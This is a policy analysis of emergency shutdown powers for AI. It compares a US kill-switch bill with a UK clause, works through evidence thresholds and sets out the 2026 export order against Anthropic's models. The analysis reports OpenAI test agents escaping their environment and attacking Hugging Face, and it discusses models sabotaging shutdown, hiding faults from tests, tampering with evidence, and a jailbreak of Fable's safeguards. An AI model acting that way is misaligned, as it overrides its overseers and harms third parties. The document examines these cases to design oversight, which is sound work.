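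In Britain, Sobel (2026) proposed a narrower definition in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. Under his New Clause 12 (NC12), a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk here means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

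The British test therefore requires both an event and a forecast. A minister could act before anyone died, but only once a network was in trouble. Under the American bill, the optional set of milder steps would apply when there was a credible risk of an incident, but an order would require that the incident had already happened.

The two definitions would apply to quite different cases, assuming that the companies and data centres were large enough to be within the law.

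| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| A public model sabotages a shutdown instruction, but nobody is hurt | Yes | Only if it has also compromised a network and this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Criminals use a public model to disable hospital networks | Clearly only after 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Yes, before anyone dies |
| A public model helps someone make a biological weapon | Probably only after 10 deaths | No, because there is no compromised network |
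| An unreleased model deceives its developer in ordinary use | No | No |

NC12 is stronger on misuse because it covers AI that people direct as well as AI that acts on its own. The American bill does not require damage to anyone's network, which makes it stronger on loss of control. Neither would give officials an early chance to stop a model that was helping with a biological weapon, although that danger is one of the main reasons for the state laws on frontier models.

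Unreleased models are a serious gap in both. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI backed Sobel's clause, said the clause would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The wording does not support this, because the AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, and must already have played a part in compromising a network. The clause mentions superintelligent AI only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an emergency.

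Size limits may create another gap. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill regulates data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. An AI chip and its share of the server use about 1.3 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt supplies roughly 770 chips, far more than are needed to run a frontier model. If Sobel's power had the same limits, a rogue system could keep running in a data centre too small for the minister to close.

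### Would either law have applied in July?

The American sponsors cited the break-in when they introduced their bill, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that they meant it to address such incidents. But as worded, the bill would probably not have given the Secretary power to act on the break-in.

The main obstacle is that the bill excludes red-teaming, in which testers attack or provoke a model to find its weaknesses, and "other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. Anadolu therefore described the break-in as a warning about what such systems could do, not necessarily as an incident that would have triggered the law.

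A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, that the agents had left theirs, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in a test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have replied that its evaluation was still running. A court might accept either reading, so an official who has to act within hours would have to do so without knowing which one applied.

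The model is a further obstacle, because OpenAI never intended to offer the prototype that did most of the damage to others. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but OpenAI released it only in July 2026, so it could not have earned the required $500 million in the previous calendar year unless officials treated all GPT models as a single technology.

People also disagree about whether the agents had an unintended goal. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called this "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". But OpenAI called the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI wanted the agents to do well in the test but did not want them to attack another company. An agent that pursues an acceptable goal by unacceptable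 methods can be as dangerous as one with a strange goal, so the bill would be clearer if it referred to unauthorised actions.

The sponsors may have finished most of the wording before they knew about the case, which would explain the poor fit. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part.

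There is a good reason to exclude tests. Researchers deliberately try to make models lie and resist shutdown to find these faults before customers do, and companies would test less if every success counted as an emergency. That reason no longer applies once an agent acts outside the test environment, so the bill could exclude conduct inside it and include anything the agent does to a computer outside it. Lawmakers would also have to extend the bill to unreleased models, or the prototype would remain exempt.

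NC12 has no exclusion for testing, but it probably would not have applied either. Hugging Face is not obviously an essential service, the prototype was not publicly available, and access to some datasets and credentials does not clearly pose a catastrophic risk. That result seems reasonable, since Hugging Face removed the intruder without ministerial intervention. If a widely available model had entered a British hospital network instead, the clause could have applied immediately, even during a test.

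An American order would have been most useful against OpenAI, where the agents continued for about a week. But the Secretary would have had to know about the agents first. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Since OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, it could have waited until 4 August to report them.

### Harm without an event

Both definitions depend on an identifiable event. Perez describes automated systems that did harm for years without such an event. American courts used software called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but the courts that heard challenges did not stop its use. In Australia, the "robodebt" system sent people false notices of welfare debts. The government had already stopped using the method when a court set aside one of these debts in November 2019.

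NC12 would not cover a case like this, because nobody has compromised a network. The American bill might, if the agency used a large enough model. The bill's harm test has no time limit and, unlike the state acts' definition of catastrophic risk, does not require a single incident, so losses could accumulate. If a model wrongly refused $500 in benefits to 2,000 people every month, the damage would be $1 million a month and would reach $100 million after eight years and four months. Even then, somebody would have to show that the developer or operator had not intended the conduct. That would have been difficult with robodebt, because the government chose the method.

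An emergency order is the wrong remedy for harm that builds up this slowly. Eight years is plenty of time for audits, complaints and a hearing, and a regulator with an ordinary power to suspend a faulty system could act long before the total reached $100 million. Perez finds existing law weak both at stopping small harms before they add up and at stopping catastrophes that move too fast for courts or agencies to gather evidence, but only the fast catastrophes require an emergency power.

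A slow change can also lead to a fast emergency. If AI systems do more and more of the design work on their successors, models could become far more capable within months without any of them misbehaving or hurting anyone. A trigger based on behaviour or harm would miss this change. AI companies have tried to define a trigger for this case.

### Capability thresholds in company policies

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to extra precautions when a model reaches a stated level of ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and has a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar "Critical Capability Levels",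 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has thresholds.

Perez compared the current versions of all three frameworks. The companies commit to delaying or withholding development or release in some circumstances, but none of the frameworks provides for halting a model already running. The thresholds therefore trigger caution about the next model, and a company that found its current model dangerous would have to improvise.

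On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a sufficient speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

A forecast about next year's models is about as early as a trigger can come, but it is very hard for an outsider to check. Officials would need the company's internal data, and even then two careful forecasters could disagree. These problems matter little while a company is only applying its own policy to itself, but they would matter a great deal if a government used the same forecast to close the company's data centres.

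The European Union has partly brought company thresholds into its regulation. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the code promises to hold back, restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, and the code lists loss of control among those risks. The developer decides what is acceptable, but the European Commission can still order a model off the market if it disagrees.

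A legislature could go further and set the same thresholds for every developer. Careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage to rivals that set their thresholds higher, and officials would have a measure that tracks the danger more closely than compute does. But the companies would still run most of the tests. If finding a dangerous ability could lead to a shutdown, managers would have a strong reason to test less thoroughly or to define the ability so narrowly that no model ever had it.

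Governments could reduce this problem by imposing only moderate duties on companies that cross the threshold. A company might have to notify officials within a day, admit government testers and rehearse a shutdown. None of these duties would interrupt service to customers, so the company would lose relatively little by reporting honestly. An order to shut down a particular model would still require evidence about that model's behaviour or the harm it had done.

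The soft pause needs a different trigger, because it would stop everyone's chips. Misbehaviour by one model is a good reason to stop only that model. A finding that AI research is accelerating across several companies would justify a general pause much better, and it could come early enough for the pause to be useful. Governments would have to agree beforehand on how to measure the acceleration and who may see the companies' data, because both would be hard to negotiate once the threshold was close.

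## How much evidence to require before acting

Officials who see a warning sign seldom know at first what it means. When one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in May 2026, the incident could have been the start of a serious escape or another fault in a test environment. A law on emergency measures therefore needs to specify how sure officials must be that the danger is real before they act.

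### The chance of danger and the cost of acting

Decision theory offers a simple rule for setting the bar. Officials should act when the probability that the danger is real, times the loss that the measure would prevent, exceeds the cost of the measure. If *p* is the probability, *L* the preventable loss and *C* the cost, they should act when

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

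The evidence threshold for a measure is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If a shutdown would come too late to stop half the damage, it would prevent half as much loss, and the threshold would double.

The rule fits two common intuitions. People want stronger evidence for more burdensome measures, and they accept weaker evidence when the danger is graver. For AI these intuitions conflict, because the most burdensome measures are also the ones people propose against the gravest dangers. Cutting the world's compute by 90 percent would do so much harm that officials should want something close to proof. But the disaster they hope to prevent might kill everyone, which suggests acting on much weaker evidence.

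A warning tends to be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 1 percent of frontier models have some dangerous property, and that a test flags 90 percent of the models that have it and 5 percent of those that do not. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged models are therefore dangerous. Although the test is fairly accurate, most of its alarms come from safe models because they are so much more common.

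A 15 percent chance of danger is enough to justify some measures but not others. If the loss a measure could prevent is 20 times its cost, the threshold is 5 percent and officials should act. If that loss is only 4 times the cost, the threshold is 25 percent and they should not act, even though the danger is now 15 times as likely as it was before the test.

If officials run a second, independent test of the same quality and it is also positive, the chance of danger rises to about 77 percent, well above both thresholds. The rule leaves out the option of waiting because it compares only acting now and not acting at all, so officials who can get a second result within the hour should usually wait for it. The 77 percent figure does not apply if the model can detect that it is being tested, because the two results are then not independent.

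A clean test result is also weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it. In this example, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. If concealment cut the detection rate to 30 percent, the chance would fall only to about 0.7 percent.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

One objection is that these numbers are guesses. Nobody has examined 10,000 frontier models, and experts disagree widely about the danger. People who accept the same test result can still reach very different conclusions if their starting estimates differ.

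| Chance of danger before the test | Chance after a positive result | Act if the loss is 20 times the cost? | Act if the loss is 4 times the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | No | No |
| 1% | 15% | Yes | No |
| 5% | 49% | Yes | Yes |

The rule can't settle a dispute between someone who initially puts the chance of danger at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 5 percent, but it can be used to work out the estimate a decision implies. An official who declines a measure that would prevent harm worth 20 times its cost must think the chance of danger is below 5 percent, and others can ask why. Some of the numbers are also easier to find than others. For example, testers can estimate a false-alarm rate by running the test on old, weak models that everyone agrees are harmless.

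Another answer is the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. If the principle were applied to AI, a company could not defeat a restriction by pointing to gaps in evidence that the company itself controls.

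The weakness of a precautionary rule is that it requires almost no evidence when the possible loss is large enough. If that loss is a million times the loss the measure would cause, a chance of more than one in a million is enough to justify acting, and nobody can rule that out for any frontier model. Officials would then have to act all the time, which supports a permanent limit but doesn't help them decide when to use an emergency power. The measure may also carry a catastrophic risk of its own. Forcing a nuclear-armed rival to close its data centres could start a war, and precaution would then count against acting as well as against waiting.

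American judges have been sceptical of precaution that treats a whole industry alike. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. As Perez recounts, a district court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department issued another order to the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this was not contempt. Deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

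A soft pause after one company's accident would invite the same challenge, unless the government could show that careful companies' machines would help a rogue system spread.

Weak evidence can be enough to justify a measure that causes little disruption. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety framework. According to Perez, OpenAI then paused the internal uses that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, while development continued. "Cannot rule out" is a very low bar, which is sensible for a company tightening its own security but would be far too low for closing every data centre in a country.

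### What the bills would make officials show

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine that a listed incident "has occurred" before issuing an order. The bill does not say how certain the Secretary must be. A past event is easier to check than a forecast, but an order can only prevent future harm, so the incident is useful as evidence of what may happen next.

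The bill would allow an order after a trivial act of concealment last week, but not if the Secretary were 90 percent sure that a model would sabotage its shutdown tomorrow and no incident had yet occurred. The FRONTIER Act's test, a finding of "imminent" catastrophic risk, is closer to the right one.

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) combines two uncertain judgements, "reasonable grounds to believe" that AI has helped to compromise a network and a "reasonable likelihood" of severe harm. It defines neither as a percentage. If a minister was 60 percent sure of the compromise and gave it a 40 percent chance of causing severe harm, a court might well accept both judgements as reasonable, but the overall chance would be 24 percent. Under the decision rule, the minister should then act only if the preventable loss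 was more than about four times the cost of acting.

The same clause sets a much lower bar for enforcement. Ministers could also receive powers to close premises or turn off systems when they reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules on equipment and exercises, or might be about to. A court would probably read these powers in light of the clause's purpose, but as worded they could allow ministers to close a data centre that was about to miss a drill, even if no catastrophe was expected.

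Neither text adopts the civil courts' usual standard that a claim must be more likely true than not. That threshold of about 50 percent suits a measure only when the loss it could prevent is twice its cost. An emergency measure against a catastrophe ought to prevent losses many times its cost, so lawmakers would be wrong to borrow the civil standard out of habit.

A low standard of evidence is safer if somebody reviews the order quickly, because a mistaken order does less damage when it ends within days. Under the American bill, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. In Britain, the minister would have to report a shutdown to Parliament within seven days. An operator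 subject to the enforcement powers could ask the High Court to cancel the minister's requirements or award compensation.

### The World Health Organization's alarms

The World Health Organization (WHO) has repeatedly had to decide whether it had enough evidence to act. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty-like set of rules in force since 2007, its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting an expert committee.

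The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) first declared a public health emergency of international concern in April 2009, for a new strain of H1N1 influenza. In June she moved to Phase 6, the highest level on a separate scale for pandemics. The disease turned out much milder than many experts had feared. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating, and some suspected it of wanting to enrich vaccine manufacturers, because Phase 6 activated some governments' contracts to buy vaccine.

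An outside committee's report, published in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no evidence of commercial influence and argued that critics should judge the decision by what people knew at the time. The early figures were alarming. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. In August 2009 the US president's science advisers published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, with a midpoint about five times the later estimate of the actual toll. Governments had to order vaccine months before anyone could tell how severe the disease was.

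But the critics were right about the trigger. The official definition of a pandemic depended only on how far a disease had spread, so a mild disease could reach the highest phase. Some governments had planned for a bird flu that killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, so they had arranged for large vaccine orders to take effect at that phase. Officials can apply such a trigger correctly and still raise what is in effect a false alarm. The committee also called the phases needlessly complex, because there were more phases than distinct responses.

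Five years later WHO made the opposite mistake. An Ebola outbreak began in West Africa in 2013, but the director-general didn't declare an emergency until 8 August 2014. By then more than 1,000 people had died, according to Akst's *WHO Unfit for Public Health Emergency*. Experienced staff and the charity Médecins Sans Frontières had sent warnings. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of independent experts, called the delays unjustifiable. The causes it listed included unreliable data, reluctance to challenge governments, and the criticism WHO had received over H1N1.

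That last cause could also affect officials who have the power to shut down AI systems. After one expensive false alarm, they may demand more evidence before acting again, even if the next danger is much graver. If they calculated the required level of evidence in advance, from the cost of a shutdown and the loss it could prevent, they would have a standard to follow after a public embarrassment.

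The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel also criticised the choice itself as a "single binary decision" and recommended an intermediate level of alert. Governments later negotiated over an "early action alert" for outbreaks that fell short of an emergency. Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer* notes that a review committee had doubted the value of a middle level because it would not make countries act on the advice they received. The amendments adopted in 2024 left out the early alert and added a higher level instead. The director-general may now declare a "pandemic emergency" when a communicable disease is spreading especially widely and severely (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*). The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 (Burci 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*), though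 the United States had rejected them that July.

The new level, the pandemic emergency, separates the early alarm from the most serious one. WHO used the distinction in May 2026, after Ebola had broken out in the Democratic Republic of Congo and reached Uganda. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports that WHO declared an international emergency based on ten laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo. WHO acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the outbreak's true scale and said it was not a pandemic emergency. The alarm was not false, since WHO (2026) was still updating its recommendations for the epidemic on 27 November.

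WHO could reasonably declare an emergency in 2026 on ten confirmed cases because a declaration brings advice, funding and closer surveillance but doesn't shut anything down by itself. An order to shut down a widely used AI system causes harm immediately, so the 2026 declaration is a better model for issuing an AI alert than for ordering a shutdown.

### Automatic halts in stock markets

WHO relies on one person's judgement to decide when to act. Stock exchanges instead use circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount.

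American regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if a major share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day (MarketBeat, 2020). According to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, the breaker had tripped only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997. It then tripped on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

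Regulators set the circuit breaker thresholds through some trial and error. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020) reports that the first threshold was 10 percent on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell 9.2 percent in the "Flash Crash", so the breaker, as designed, did not halt trading. Most people concluded that a halt would have been better, and regulators lowered the threshold.

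China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in an index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. On both days, the index went from the 5 percent limit to the 7 percent limit within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators withdrew the system on the evening of 7 January.

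Many traders blamed a "magnet effect", in which people who fear being trapped by a halt sell early and so cause it. MIT Sloan describes a model of this effect that compares simulated markets with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices became more volatile near the threshold, and the chance of reaching it rose faster and faster.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* examined 3,271 interruptions on two European trading venues and found no magnet effect. Trading slowed as prices approached the limit, whether or not traders knew where the limit was. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that American prices did seem to fall faster towards the threshold in March 2020. But on three of the four days the market then steadied near 7 percent for most of the day, and nobody knows what it would have done without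 a breaker.

The design of the limits probably explains some of the difference. In China, the second limit was only two percentage points beyond the first and stopped trading until the next day, so traders had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed after the first halt. The American market has six percentage points between its first two limits, and neither stops trading for long.

### Rules, judgement and smaller steps

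An automatic trigger is fast, nobody can lobby it, and it avoids the hesitation of 2014. Even a strict rule loses much of this advantage if a person has to carry it out. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that pilots do so only about 3 percent of the time.

Circuit breakers suit automation for reasons that mostly do not apply to AI. A share index is public, exact and very hard to fake, and a mistaken halt delays trading by only 15 minutes. No index measures how close an AI system is to escaping control. An automatic trigger would have to rely on something narrower that somebody could tamper with, such as an alarm in monitoring software. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had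 accidentally shut the plant down.

Automatic responses suit small, reversible steps. Software could cut an agent's internet access whenever it makes an unauthorised connection, much as sensors in a chemical plant start a shutdown when the pressure passes a set limit. If the alarm is false, engineers can restore access within hours. Larger measures need a person to judge whether the alarm makes sense. A law can limit delay by requiring a decision, with published reasons, within a fixed number of hours of a serious warning.

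Buterin's proposal combines official judgement with an automatic stop by requiring weekly signatures to keep AI chips running. If officials do nothing, the developer can usually continue, but here the chips would stop. A quarrel among the signing bodies could therefore shut down the world's AI chips without any evidence of danger.

The option of a smaller step can also raise the amount of evidence needed to justify a shutdown. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm. Shutting it down causes 25 units of harm and would prevent all 100. Cutting off its internet access causes 2 and would prevent 40. If officials can only shut the model down, they should do so once the chance that it is dangerous reaches 25 percent. If they can also cut off internet access, they should do that from 5 percent. A shutdown causes 23 more units of harm than cutting off access and would prevent 60 more,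 so it becomes the better choice only above about 38 percent.

The smaller step thus lets officials act sooner and makes full shutdowns rarer. After the positive test in the earlier example, with the chance of danger at 15 percent, they could cut off internet access while they ran a second test. The smallest step is to ask for more information. Under the EU's AI Act, Perez notes, a panel of independent scientists can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk. The alert may prompt an evaluation but does not stop the model.

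Graduated steps work badly against a system that reacts to the first one. If cutting a model's internet access would prompt it to use another route it had already prepared, officials might get only one chance and should start with a shutdown. Officials can also use small steps to avoid a shutdown, choosing another mild restriction each week because it is easier to defend. A graduated plan therefore needs to list the steps and state the conditions for moving from one to the next.

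### Whether developers would rush or hide

AI developers could rush to act before a restriction takes effect, as traders do near a price limit. A company that expected a restriction on training might start its largest run early, release a model before officials could stop it, or copy a model's weights to servers abroad. The soft pause would give every company this motive, because all of them would lose their chips regardless of what they had done. If industry-wide acceleration triggered the pause, companies rushing to act before it could add to that acceleration.

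Nobody has tested this with AI companies, and the European trading study is a reason not to assume it. Some restrictions would also be hard to avoid by acting early. Training a frontier model takes months, so a company would gain little by starting early if the limit covered runs already in progress, and it would have less to fear from a short restriction.

The greater worry is that developers will hide evidence. They hold most of the evidence about their models' abilities, whereas share prices are public, so the Ebola outbreak is a closer parallel here than the stock market. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that went beyond WHO's advice, and the affected countries suffered for having reported the disease. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel saw this as a clear disincentive to openness and found that some national authorities had at first denied cases. It suggested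 insurance that would pay countries during an outbreak to reduce the economic damage.

A government could treat AI developers similarly by reducing penalties for a company that reports a problem promptly, or by compensating it for a mistaken order. OpenAI's announcement about Astra suggests that companies will sometimes disclose an uncomfortable result when the consequences are moderate. But OpenAI chose those consequences itself, and it might have been less forthcoming if the same disclosure had led the government to order a shutdown.

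Officials can also rely less on the company's account. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do this, though Perez points out that it would depend on contracts rather than law.

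In future, the managers themselves may not know the truth. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to obscure the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence for such assessments, but Perez considers this a poor answer to a system that can tamper with the evidence. High standards make sense for a claim that a model is safe, but if officials demanded equally strong proof of danger before restricting a model, the models best at concealment would be the hardest to stop.

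## The risk that the power is misused

A low bar for evidence helps officials stop a dangerous model that hides its faults, but it also helps an official who wants to stop a model for some other reason. Misuse here means using or threatening to use an emergency power when the danger it exists to address does not justify it.

An official may use a supposed danger as a pretext for another aim, such as punishing a critic. Even when the danger is real, the official may stop one company and leave equally dangerous rivals alone. Officials can also hint at a shutdown to get a contract, a concession or silence. And an official who sincerely believes in a danger can stop far more than it warrants.

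A court can correct honest overreach by finding that a milder measure would have been enough, without deciding whether anyone acted in bad faith. Pretext is harder to prove because officials seldom write down their real motives. Comparing how several companies were treated reveals selective use, but the first company to receive an order has nothing to compare itself with. Leverage is the hardest to catch because, if the company gives in, there is no order for a court to review.

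### Why emergency powers invite misuse

An official who wants to target one company can do so more easily with an emergency order than with an audit rule. The order can single out that company before it has a chance to respond, while an audit rule would also apply to its competitors.

Secrecy makes an emergency order harder to challenge. Publishing a method for getting around a model's safeguards would help attackers, so officials have a legitimate reason to withhold evidence that critics need. The conditions for an order also tend to be vague, because lawmakers cannot foresee every danger and don't want to exclude a serious one.

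Slow court review gives officials leverage over companies even if every judge is fair. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $50 million a day and a court would take 60 days to cancel a baseless order. The company would lose $3 billion before the court ruled. If it thinks an official who threatens such an order is 20 percent likely to issue it, its expected loss is $600 million, and it has reason to accept any demand that costs less. If a court could rule in five days, the expected loss would be $50 million, so fast review weakens threats even when they never reach a court.

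### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest thing so far to an emergency shutdown of a frontier model took place under export law in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to approved organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent attempts at a cyberattack.

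Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

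The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. White House officials told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

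The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the order at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreign nationals in any country, including its own foreign staff, access either model. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

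#### What the government feared

The administration never published its reasons, but officials and advisers gave some to journalists and on social media. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's reaction to the warning.

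Officials may have had another reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 approved by the government, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

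The government's case is reasonable on the facts it had that Friday. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. A company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic then reported that the safeguards could be bypassed, and Anthropic would not pause. Officials had a few hours to decide and could not be sure that a narrow jailbreak would stay narrow. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts much of the order's legal reasoning, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some basis in public facts.

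#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

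Later tests supported the company on the main technical point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had written code to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small and fairly old Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom the company showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had only asked the kind of question that defenders need AI to answer.

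The legal basis was also weak. Export law covers the transfer of technology, and somebody who types a question into Fable never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the power already existed. One regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

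Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic. He considers the legal framework plausible, particularly for the weights and perhaps for dangerous outputs, but he calls the order "standardless" and wants Congress to write a proper procedure.

#### The return of the models

On 26 June, Lutnick let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

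Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, quickly share information about jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department lifted the controls after the company agreed to security commitments. Some of these commitments extended work Anthropic was already doing with the government, so not all were concessions.

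#### Which kind of misuse, if any

There is fairly strong evidence that officials overreached in good faith. If weaker public models could do everything in Amazon's demonstration, taking Fable away from hundreds of millions of people did little to stop attackers. The order was about foreigners, but it also cut off Americans, including people using the models to repair software. Officials may have had secret evidence that would change this judgement, but they have not published any.

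It is harder to assess whether the government used the power selectively. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. That distinction would be fair if the government feared Mythos's full abilities, but Amazon's demonstration did not reveal them. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest. Anthropic was therefore not the only company under pressure, though it was the one that received an order with criminal penalties.

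The episode gave the government leverage, whether or not anyone had planned it. Ten days before the shutdown order, the president had issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation and declined to create compulsory licensing. After the shutdown, every developer knew that refusing the government might lead to a similar order. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

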